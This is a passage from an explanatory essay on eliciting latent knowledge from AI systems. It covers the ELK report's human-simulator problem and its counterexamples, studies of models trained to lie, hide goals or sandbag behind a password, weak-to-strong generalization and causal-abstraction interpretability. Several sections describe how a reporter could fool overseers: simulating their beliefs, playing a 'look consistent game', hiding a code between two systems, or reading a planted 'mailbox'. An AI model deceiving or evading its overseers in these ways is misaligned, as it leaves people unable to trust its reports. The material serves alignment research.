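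Another example in the same work involves people who believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, and an AI system that represents viruses instead. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. They would want it to answer no if a poisoner made the guests ill, even if people would infer miasma. A human simulator answers yes both times without contradicting itself. An overseer can't know that the second answer is wrong without a view about which cause the word "miasma" refers to. Christiano and colleagues regarded such unclear cases as a problem for philosophy and concentrated on questions like the one about the diamond.

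### Making simulation harder than translation

Both reporters could give the same answers in training, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the reporters compute those answers. They considered several *regularizers*, which are training penalties that depend on a feature of the computation, such as the reporter's size, and tried to find a counterexample to each.

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because it needs to specify only how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But translation becomes more complex as the predictor's model of the world becomes more detailed. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If the predictor represents single cells, while people recognise only larger objects that drift or flicker, the direct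 translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and these hardly get longer as the objects get bigger.

Penalising computation time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues found it more promising. The direct translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to work out a person's conclusions from scratch. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make the human simulator too slow.

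A third penalty applies to reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator needs the finished video. The penalty fails when a careful robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point finishes earlier than an honest one, so it receives a smaller penalty.

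Overseers could also test whether a reporter works with other predictors. The direct translator is specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language, so it should produce gibberish when connected to another. The human simulator should give sensible answers with any predictor that forecasts video in the same format, and overseers could penalise it for that. But it could avoid the penalty by memorising what its original predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for all others. This takes little memory if the predictor is simple to describe, such as a simulation of many atoms that obey a few laws.

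### The look-consistent game

The last regularizer checks consistency across many cases at once. Overseers might find two nearly identical scenes, with obvious tampering in one and none visible in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the first, it may be simulating the overseers.

Christiano and colleagues also gave a numerical example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him, which it does 1% of the time. There is also a 1% chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe. Some plans repeatedly access the same place in the computer's memory. People notice this and think it is harmless, but it is a first step towards corrupting the camera, and the predictor has learned that such plans lead to tampering 49% of the time.

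For these plans, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe in about half of cases. A person who sees the diamond can think of two explanations, that the vault stopped the robber or that someone tampered with the camera, and considers them equally likely. The human simulator therefore gives each explanation a probability of about 25% overall. It almost never reports both together, because either one alone explains the video.

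| For plans that repeatedly access the memory | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if they were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, according to the reporter | 0.5% | under 1% |

The direct translator treats tampering and a successful defence as independent, but the human simulator makes them look as if they prevent each other. Overseers could penalise this strange correlation without knowing what the memory access does. This check separates the two reporters, but overseers need more than consistency to use it, because the human simulator's probabilities are coherent. They look suspicious only to someone who doesn't expect the two events to exclude each other.

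The human simulator would now have to play what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It could start from its usual answers, search for correlations that overseers would find strange, and adjust the answers to remove them. This requires finding where people's expectations are wrong, which might mean running the predictor many times. However, a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal enough of those mistakes. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, this extra work could still take less computation than translating.

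Christiano and colleagues suspected that there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise consistency checks would determine the truth by themselves. In practice, people also seem to need other grounds, such as a preference for simple theories, to choose between consistent stories. In a comment under his earlier post, Christiano likewise relied on coherence only in combination with other knowledge. He and his co-authors called the argument "very far from watertight" and thought there might be a check that makes honesty much easier than cheating. Christiano put the chance that a method could work for every possible model at perhaps 50%.

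The approach that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents as most exciting is to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room now to be there a minute later. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor's own variables are linked this way, whereas the human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. The report did not yet have a definition of a "reason" precise enough to use in training.

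### Proposals from a competition

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, each for an idea that overcame all the counterexamples published by then. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main groups of proposals and gives a new counterexample to each.

Some entrants suggested rewarding variety in the reporter's answers, because when two situations produce the same video, the human simulator answers identically in both, while the direct translator can tell them apart. However, a reporter could use the predictor's activations as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary, and each set would be coherent, but they would be unrelated to the diamond.

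Others proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. Random stories wouldn't obviously earn this reward, but the two systems could develop a code that carries information in the reporter's choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't judge. Limiting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder. It doesn't prevent made-up answers about the far side of the moon, which hardly affect any other answer. What people see can constrain answers about whether someone has tampered with the camera just as little.

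One proposal is to penalise answers that change suddenly when the situation barely changes. Suppose a robber hides a theft from the camera with a screen, and puts the screen up faster on each attempt until it goes up between two frames of the video. On that attempt, the human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the situation has barely changed. We could penalise such jumps if small changes in the predictor's activations always corresponded to small changes in the world. But the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect. The answers of the direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, would then jump too.

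Training several reporters and keeping the ones that agree doesn't help much, because human simulators agree with one another. Christiano and colleagues instead advised training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if even one reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is probably reading the predictor, unless training has rewarded it for raising alarms or for being different.

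One prize-winning idea was to ask about situations the overseers invent. They choose a question and a new answer, such as "The diamond is not in the vault", and look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer. They then recompute everything that depends on the change, ask further questions, and judge whether the answers are plausible. Because the overseers chose the new answer, they know the diamond is gone even if the video still shows it. The answers of a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer won't reflect that knowledge.

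The counterexample is a reporter that uses one part of the predictor's state as a mailbox. If the mailbox looks normal, the reporter simulates an ordinary viewer. If something has altered the mailbox, the reporter reads the alteration as a message, such as "the diamond is gone", and simulates a viewer who believes that. Writing the message changes the predictor's state less than a realistic theft would, so the search for the smallest change finds the message, and the reporter's later answers are all consistent with it.

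These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often it would. Most of them assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating, and whether that is true depends on what a real network has learned.

### Models that contradict themselves

The models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) answer truthfully or falsely depending on which character the prompt names. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong, so the false answers had not replaced the correct information. An overseer whose prompts name only one character might never find a contradiction. A search for truth can also find a character's view instead, as the probes did with Alice's opinions.

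Wang and colleagues compared many methods for making models honest or detecting their lies in five settings. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user implied a harmful purpose, but otherwise answered them correctly. In another, they trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. The other settings involved a model that does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password, a model trained to hide its goal, and prompts that pressure a model to lie. The methods could use labelled examples from unrelated tasks, but none from the setting being tested.

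On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Training them on examples of honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asks for honesty raised it to 65%. To detect lies, Wang and colleagues showed a model its own earlier conversation and asked whether it contained false statements. With this method, the model ranked a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one 82% of the time. Honesty training and prompting increased this to 88%. Wang and colleagues stopped pursuing truth probes because the probes did poorly in the first two settings they tried.

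One consistency check is to ask a model about its own statements in a new conversation, and here it worked fairly well. Models that had learned to lie about something often recognised the lie when they saw it quoted. Wang and colleagues took this as some evidence that lies that hold up across many contexts may not easily arise by default, but they had not tried hard to build models that lie coherently. A human simulator would defend its false answers in every conversation, as long as people would believe them.

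An admission is also weak evidence of what a model represents. In the password setting, Wang and colleagues let the model continue the conversation after it had solved a maths problem. It admitted that 77% of its wrong solutions were wrong, but it also said the same of 40% of its correct ones. Both kinds of admission contradict the earlier answer, so an overseer who could not do the maths would not know which admissions to believe.

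A model's lies can also conflict with its behaviour. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, but deny having it. The most effective way to reveal the secrets was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. An overseer can compare a chat model's denials with what it does, but a reporter that only answers questions gives her no separate behaviour to compare.

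Researchers need evidence of what a model believes before they can call its statement a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, accepts evidence from training. A model counts as believing a statement if it predicts some of its training data well and could not do so without treating the statement as true. This standard doesn't depend on the model's answers, but researchers must know what the training data contained to apply it.

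*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests whether consistent answers to neighbouring questions predict which of a model's original answers will hold up, for instance when the researchers ask it to reconsider. The original questions are ones the model answered correctly every time the researchers asked. Checking neighbouring questions is stricter than repeating one question, but because all the original answers are correct, the test can't show whether the check would expose false answers that are consistent with each other.

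*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which a model may have no fixed answer to report. One model receives ten numbers and is supposed to secretly pick one, and another tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If the first model never picks a number, it can still avoid contradicting itself as long as at least one of the ten numbers fits all its answers. Eventually only one number is left, the second model guesses it, and the transcript is the same as if the first model had picked that number at the start. Researchers could return to the middle of the game and ask different questions. If the game then ended with a different number, the model had not settled on one.

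## What background knowledge about language has to supply

Researchers who catch a model lying usually rely on more than a contradiction. They may know what was in its training data, or see it act on information that it denies having. Christiano never claimed that consistency was enough on its own, but the commenter objected that other knowledge about language, rather than consistency, then seemed to fix nearly all of the meaning. Whether that objection is fair depends on what the knowledge consists of and how the checks use it.

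### What the checks can teach

Christiano replied in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* that a model can have a lot of information about tone and still be unable to answer a question about it. Suppose someone asks "Is the writer angry?" and gives no examples. The model may track the writer's mood, the hostility of her words, and how offended the recipient will be, since all three help predict the next line. But it may be unable to identify which of them the question is about, or to express a pattern in its activations in English.

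Checks can narrow this down. Angry people are usually angry about something, so overseers can ask what the writer is angry about. If the model has been reporting whether the recipient is likely to take offence, its answers will often fit badly. Christiano wanted overseers to go much further and make the model explain in English what contributes to tone, why it thinks this letter has the tone it has, and even what tone various English sentences have. An overseer who knows no French can judge all of these explanations to some extent, and Christiano thought that together they would mostly settle what the question means.

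The commenter accepted that fine-tuning would give the model extra information about what questions about tone mean and how to answer them, which it might not get from practice on grammar and definitions. But the commenter added that fine-tuning could provide this information through correct answers as well as through consistency checks.

Most of what these checks enforce is also knowledge of English. Every consistency check combines a general requirement that certain sentences not all be true with a list of those sentences. A textbook can supply the list for the rules of logic, but for a rule such as "a calm letter is not an angry one", whoever writes the list has to know what "calm" and "angry" mean.

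### Three features and three words

A small example shows how background knowledge and consistency checks work together. Suppose a researcher finds three features, P, Q and R, in a model that reads French letters. She has reason to think they correspond to the words "furious", "angry" and "calm", but she doesn't know which is which. Any feature might also be reversed, so that it is on when its word does not apply. There are 6 ways to match the features with the words and 2³ = 8 ways to choose their directions, giving 48 interpretations. She runs the model on many letters and finds four combinations of features being on and off.

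| Kind of letter | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | on | off |
| B | off | on | off |
| C | off | off | on |
| D | off | off | off |

Knowing what "and" and "not" mean doesn't help her, because all three words obey the same logic. Now she adds two facts about English, that every furious letter is angry and that no calm letter is angry. Only 2 of the 48 interpretations fit. In one, P means "furious", Q means "angry" and R means "calm". In the other, P means "calm", Q means "not angry" and R means "furious".

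The two interpretations disagree about whether each letter is angry, so one labelled letter is enough to decide between them. Without the two facts about English, she might need six labelled answers, even if she chose the questions well. She might not need any labels. If P is on for one letter in fifty and R is on for most, the mirror image implies that most people write furious letters, which she knows is false.

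In this example, she needs both the facts about English and a way to test them against the model's features on many letters. Neither is useful alone, so it makes little sense to credit one over the other. But the commenter was right that the logical form of the checks contributes nothing until somebody supplies the content.

The example assumes, in the researcher's favor, that the features stand for these three words. A feature that is on when a letter would *seem* angry to most readers could pass the same tests, as long as seeming furious, angry and calm are related in the same way as being furious, angry and calm.

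### What each kind of knowledge rules out

| Known beforehand | Wrong interpretations it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The meanings of logical words | Those that reverse true and false throughout | Any exchange of words with the same logic, such as "angry" and "tired" |
| Relations among terms | Those in which the terms are related differently | Mirror images, and "seems angry" in place of "angry" |
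| Typical uses | Those that make rare things common, or take a remark too literally | Words that people use on nearly the same occasions |
| Labelled examples | Those that get the labelled answers wrong | Those that go wrong only where nobody can supply a label |
| Assumptions about the speaker | Those that make the speaker absurd, badly informed or dishonest | Any that fit the assumptions, which may be false |

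People typically use language with conventions that let them leave things out. A reader of one of Christiano's posts gave the example of a security officer who asks whether anyone entered a data centre. "No one did" is a reasonable answer even if an authorised employee went in, because the officer wants to know about intruders. An overseer who took the sentence literally would penalise an honest answer. But if the overseer lets the model decide what is too obvious to mention, the model could leave out an intruder.

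Labelled examples are the most direct kind of knowledge, but poor labels can do harm. Wen and colleagues prompted the model with 48 human-labelled examples for the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote. Only 53.8% of those labels were correct, and the model did worse with them than with the labels it had found itself.

### Assuming that the speaker is sensible

People often work out what a stranger means without labelled examples, by assuming that she is reasonable and can see what is in front of her. In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of interpretation on this assumption. He imagined an interpreter who can tell which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and when, but doesn't know what the sentences mean or what the speaker believes. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" while it is raining, the sentence might mean that it is raining, or it might mean that it is snowing and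 Kurt has mistaken the rain for snow.

Davidson's *principle of charity* breaks the deadlock by having the interpreter assume that Kurt is mostly consistent and, by her own standards, mostly right. She notices that he and his neighbours accept "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, and concludes that the sentence means that it is raining. Davidson also described a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl". The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably sees the mast's position correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently.

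Lewis's 1974 paper combines several principles for interpreting a person called Karl. His version of charity credits Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires we would have if we had lived his life. This allows for honest mistakes, since Karl may have had misleading evidence. The beliefs and desires should also make sense of what Karl does. When Karl speaks, the interpreter assumes that people in his community normally try to tell the truth, and that fairly simple rules give the meanings of their sentences. For a language model, the interpreter could ask what a sensible reader of its training text would conclude.

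Both versions go beyond consistency by relating what a speaker says to his surroundings. But if the interpreter requires him to be right too often, she will misread him. The philosopher Richard Grandy imagined a guest who arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man he can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party, but he is out of sight in the garden. The guest would be right if he meant the man in the garden, but he has obviously made a mistake about the man in front of him. Grandy proposed that interpreters should look for understandable beliefs instead of true ones.

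This works between people because they make similar mistakes for similar reasons. We know much less about which mistakes would be understandable for a neural network. Its states may not amount to beliefs or desires, and an interpreter who assumes they do may attribute human motives to the network that it doesn't have. Charity also makes it harder for an overseer to learn something new, as the prior did in the example of the whales and turtles.

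She could make a worse mistake by choosing whichever internal state agrees with her most often. A state that tracks the truth will disagree with her whenever she is wrong, so charity would lead her instead to one that always matches her opinions, which is the state a human simulator relies on. Lewis's assumption that speakers normally try to tell the truth is no safer, because an overseer needs an interpretation partly to find out whether the model is honest.

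### Making honesty pay for itself

A direct translator has to know how people use words. So does a human simulator, because it predicts what people would say. Christiano tried to use this overlap to favor the direct translator earlier in 2021, before he and his co-authors published the vault thought experiment.

He imagined a model that watches several days of video and answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Whichever method it uses to answer, it needs a detailed model of the world, including the people in it. A human simulator needs little else, because it can look up in that model how those people would answer. A direct translator also needs all the rules that connect the world model to English. If training favours simple solutions, it will favour the simulator.

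Christiano measured simplicity in bits, where it takes n bits to pick out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. For illustration, he supposed that the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, that the simulator takes another 1,000, and that the translator takes another 10,000. He proposed learning both ways of answering together, in two stages:

1. Choose the simulator, the translator and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
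2. Fill in the rest of the world model, including the people, and accept only versions in which the simulator and the translator agree on a set of training questions.

The agreement in the second stage is a very strict consistency check. Christiano supposed that if we filled in the people at random, the probability that they would use English correctly would be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the same as for a translator chosen at random. Once we require the people to agree with the translator, we no longer need 10,000 bits to describe how they use English. The second stage then takes N/2 − 10,000 bits, and the total is N + 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone. The saving offsets the translator's own complexity because the rules of English no longer have to be specified twice.

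This only produces a tie, and it requires a large set of training questions with correct answers. To break the tie, Christiano wanted to add questions that people get wrong at first but get right after a more careful investigation with help from AI. A model that predicts people's first answers would fail on these, but one that predicts the results of the investigation would pass, so he also had to assume that the second model would be more complex than the first. He called his assumptions somewhat heroic and did not expect the details to survive. Later that year he described a case that the scheme doesn't seem to handle, in which the model and the people divide up the world differently. The translator needs a correspondence between the two, which may be more complex to specify than the human view of the world itself.

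A reader commenting on another researcher's follow-up post raised a different objection. To answer honestly, a model has to work out what is true and then choose which truths to mention. Agreement on questions with definite answers, such as how many chairs are in a room, may teach it to put any single statement it has deduced into English. But if someone asks how to design a chair, the model has to select from everything it has deduced, and a good selection depends on what that person values. Overseers can rarely be sure of the right answer to such a question, so they cannot safely include it in the training set. The reader admitted that the ability to select might still generalize from the simpler questions, but suspected that a model that selected well would be doing something close to predicting people.

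Christiano thought overseers could get honest answers to closed questions and then use a debate to choose the better answer to an open question. The reader replied that this moves the problem to the judge, who might also learn to predict human judgements instead of judging honestly.

Finding out what an internal representation means mostly requires translating single statements into English. But someone who doesn't know what to ask also needs to be told what is relevant. In the vault example, a reporter could truthfully answer every yes-or-no question and never mention the screen in front of the camera.

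### Experiments with partial supervision

In practice, overseers will probably have reliable labels for some questions and poor labels, or none, for the rest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the case of poor labels by using a small language model in place of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

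(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model).

If those three accuracies are 75%, 60% and 90%, in that order, the large model has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about that much on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It outperformed the smaller model probably because it already knew how to do the task and needed the labels only to identify which task it was. This resembles Christiano's account of what coherence training teaches.

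Burns and colleagues improved the result to nearly 80% with an *auxiliary confidence loss*, an extra training term that rewards the large model for trusting its own answers. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives the loss as

(1 − γ) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + γ × CE(student's prediction, student's own answer).

Cross-entropy (CE) measures how badly a prediction fits a label. When the label is simply "true" or "false", it is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for that label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines the student's own answer as its prediction rounded to "true" or "false" at some threshold. The weight γ starts at zero and rises during training.

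Suppose the student gives "true" a probability of 0.8, the weak label is "false", and the threshold is one half. If we consider only this example and γ is 0.25, the probability falls below one half, the student's answer changes to "false", and both terms of the loss then push the probability down further. If γ is 0.75, the probability settles at 0.75 and the answer remains "true". The loss lets a confident student keep an answer that contradicts the weak label, which helps only if the student is usually right when it is confident.

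The gains depend on the setting. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement from the confidence loss with GPT-2 series models on a test of harmlessness. This may be partly because the researchers gave the loss a weight of 0.2 so that the weak labels would dominate. Burns and colleagues also had no method that worked in every setting. Their results were particularly poor when they trained models to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Further training on unlabeled text from that task helped most, which suggests that the models' limited knowledge of the subject was part of the problem.

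*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. Its proposed explanation is *complementary knowledge*, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't. Out of every 100 questions, the teacher gets 30 wrong. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the student already knows the answers to 18 of those 30, and it can reach 75% by keeping some of them and learning from the teacher elsewhere. If the student gets those 30 wrong too, it has no such answers to keep.

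Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiments. Their large models may not have already represented how a small model errs, whereas future models will probably represent human errors very well, which would make it easier for them to imitate a human teacher. The large models were also trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks. If a model has learned something that no person knows, its training text won't contain an explanation of it.

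*Easy-to-hard generalization* uses correct labels, but only for easy questions, as with the probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on number comparisons. They cite Bao and colleagues (2025), whose probes were trained on simple true and false statements and also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. In Canavan and colleagues' own early tests on maths problems, adding other sets of easy statements to the comparisons made little difference, so a shortage of such labels may not be the problem.

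Researchers have combined labels for easy questions with a search that uses no labels. They hoped the search would find the concepts that stand out in the hard questions and the labels would rule out the irrelevant ones. This method is close to Christiano's scheme, but it helped only in some cases. Wang and colleagues had more success with labelled examples of honesty from unrelated tasks, but their models still lied in many cases.

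### Separating the contributions

When Christiano proposed the French experiment, he knew of nobody who planned to run it, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run it as he described. The combined methods that Canavan and colleagues tested are a close variant, with important differences. Christiano wanted overseers to question a model about its explanations, but the models in these tests only judged whether statements were true. The consistency condition was also little more than the negation rule.

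To find out what each ingredient contributes, researchers could train several versions of the same model and vary three things:

- whether its pretraining text includes English discussions of French
- whether it gets coherence training on questions about tone
- how many correct answers about tone it sees, for instance 0, 10, 100 or 1,000.

All versions would be trained on plenty of French, since otherwise they would have no knowledge of it to report. The first condition tests Christiano's worry that models' training data already includes many people honestly answering questions about French. Bilingual speakers would grade every version's answers about tone.

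| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Versions that have read discussions of French do well even without coherence training | Pretraining supplied the background knowledge |
| Coherence training helps only those versions | The checks bring out that knowledge but cannot replace it |
| Coherence training also helps the other versions | The checks teach the model what the questions mean |
| With coherence training, the model needs fewer labels for the same accuracy | The checks extend each label to other answers, as in the example of the three features |
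| Coherence training makes answers more consistent but no more accurate | The model has learned to bluff |

Correct answers about French letters also teach the model facts about French. To avoid this, researchers could give some versions labelled answers about the tone of English sentences, which would explain the question without adding facts about French. They would also have to keep the model's size fixed. One commenter under Christiano's post expected that making a model ten times bigger would improve its translations more than a better training objective would. For explanations of sentences, Christiano expected a model trained on coherence and similar tasks to beat one ten times its size. He was less sure this would hold if the larger model also saw examples of the similar tasks in its prompt.

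*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* also suggests training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or training on school-level texts and testing on college-level ones. A third suggestion is to train one model both to play the board game Go and to answer questions in English, then ask it whether a group of stones is alive or dead. All discussion of Go would be easier to remove from a model's training text than all discussion of French, and experienced players could still grade the answers.

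## What the network's own computation adds

The researcher who matched three features with "furious", "angry" and "calm" only observed when the features were on. She could not rule out that one of them meant "seems angry" instead of "angry". With access to the network, she could also change a feature and see what the network does differently. Two features that are on for the same letters may have different effects, so these experiments can rule out some interpretations that fit all her observations.

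### Changing one step of a calculation

Researchers use the theory of *causal abstraction* to describe what such experiments show. An algorithm that people can understand is an abstraction of a network if some mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's steps correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm checks whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the two results.

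A very small network can also solve the puzzle. In this simplified version of Geiger and colleagues' example, 0 stands for a circle or a smile and 1 for a square or a frown. The four pictures are x₁ to x₄, and the network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

It then compares h₁ + h₂ with h₃ + h₄ and answers "yes" if the two sums are equal. Since h₁ and h₂ are equal only when the shapes match, we can map these two units to the step "the shapes match". We can map h₃ and h₄ to "the faces match" for the same reason.

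To test the mapping, we give the network a circle, a square and two smiles. The four units are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the answer is "no". We then run the network on two circles and two smiles, which makes h₁ and h₂ both 0, and copy those two values into the first run. The answer changes to "yes", although the shapes in that run still differ. The algorithm's answer also becomes "yes" when we change "the shapes match" from false to true. This kind of swap is called an *interchange intervention*. Researchers score a mapping by the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the corresponding change.

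More generally, let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i).

This rules out reading the units backwards. If we took equal values of h₁ and h₂ to mean that the shapes differ, we would be wrong whenever we showed the network two circles. But we know this only because we know what the pictures show. The network would compute the same thing if the pictures showed hats and shoes. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and leave open where those meanings come from. For a language model the assumption is often reasonable, since its inputs and outputs are texts that people can read.

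Interventions could also help with the vault. Suppose a robber will put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, take the diamond, and remove the screen an hour later. An overseer finds a pattern in the predictor that she thinks stands for the diamond. If she is right, changing it from "gone" to "in the vault" should leave the first hour of the predicted video unchanged, but the diamond should appear on the pedestal when the screen is removed. If the pattern stands for the camera's current image, the change should affect the predicted video immediately. She could then test which kind of pattern a reporter's answers depend on.

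### When the mapping does the work

Trained networks rarely keep each step of an algorithm in its own units. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network trained on the matching puzzle. The researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to sets of individual units until they rotated the space of activations in a layer, which let a step correspond to a direction involving many units. A rotation is a *linear* map, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

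The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complex as we like, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
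- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the activations identify the input exactly. A complex enough mapping can therefore compute from them what any algorithm would have computed at any step, even if the network never computed it. The mapping can also assign to each swap activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Like Putnam's argument, the proof shows that unwanted interpretations exist, but not that anyone would find them.

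Sutter and colleagues looked for the two matching steps in a small network they trained to solve the matching puzzle, with four numbers in place of each picture. They compared linear mappings with flexible non-linear ones. The linear mappings' score fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the steps were no longer easy to find there. The non-linear mappings scored almost perfectly in every layer, but they also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

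The results were more extreme with Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to finish a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm had one intermediate step, which checked whether the giver was the person named first. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a non-linear mapping scored 100% on untrained models of every size tested. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping was almost perfect from the start of training.

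The proof doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't do the task. They contained no learned step to find, so the mapping must have supplied the solution. An overseer with such a mapping could conclude that a network represents whatever she had in mind, whether or not it does.

The mappings scored low when the test sentences contained names absent from their training data. A mapping that had found a real step for identifying the giver should not depend on particular names. For the matching puzzle, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item before working out the answer. All the mappings for this algorithm scored around 50%, probably because even the flexible ones were too small.

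Researchers have called the choice between linear and unrestricted mappings a dilemma. Linear mappings may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, but unrestricted mappings can find almost anything.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Ambiguity also arises without elaborate mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute *exclusive or*, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations.

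An even smaller network shows how several explanations can arise. One unit counts the inputs that are on, and another counts those that are off. The output is the smaller of the two counts, and anything above 0 means "on".

| Inputs | Count of inputs on | Count of inputs off | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One on, one off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two interpretations of the units fit every row. In one, the units mean "at least one input is on" and "at least one input is off", and the output is on when both are true. In the other, they mean "both inputs are on" and "both inputs are off", and the output is on when neither is true.

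An interchange intervention can distinguish the two interpretations, which observing the network could not do. If we copy the first unit's 2 from the last row into the first row, both counts are 2, so the output is on. The first interpretation predicts this, because at least one input is now on and at least one is off. The second predicts that the output will be off, because the output should be on only when both of its conditions are false, and both now count as true.

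Interventions did not single out one explanation of Méloux and colleagues' network. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute exclusive or correctly on their own. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Each interpretation describes the circuit as simple logical steps and fits its activations. These counts exclude interpretations that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1. They then took two algorithms for exclusive or and used interchange interventions to look for each one in the network. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

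Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same units for many tasks. But nobody can list all the explanations for a language model. Méloux and colleagues also still found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

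Having several explanations isn't always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can describe the same circuit at different levels of detail, and that the circuit itself counts as a trivial description. Méloux and colleagues' explanations conflict more seriously, since they describe different steps at the same level or put the same step in different places. But they all give the same output for each input, so someone who only wants to predict the network's output can use any of them.

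An overseer who wants to know what an intermediate state stands for is worse off, because the explanations differ on the intermediate steps. Keeping only the explanations with the fewest parts helps a little, but in these experiments more than one remained. Méloux and colleagues add that physics has similar cases, such as two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same observations.

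### Which mappings to allow

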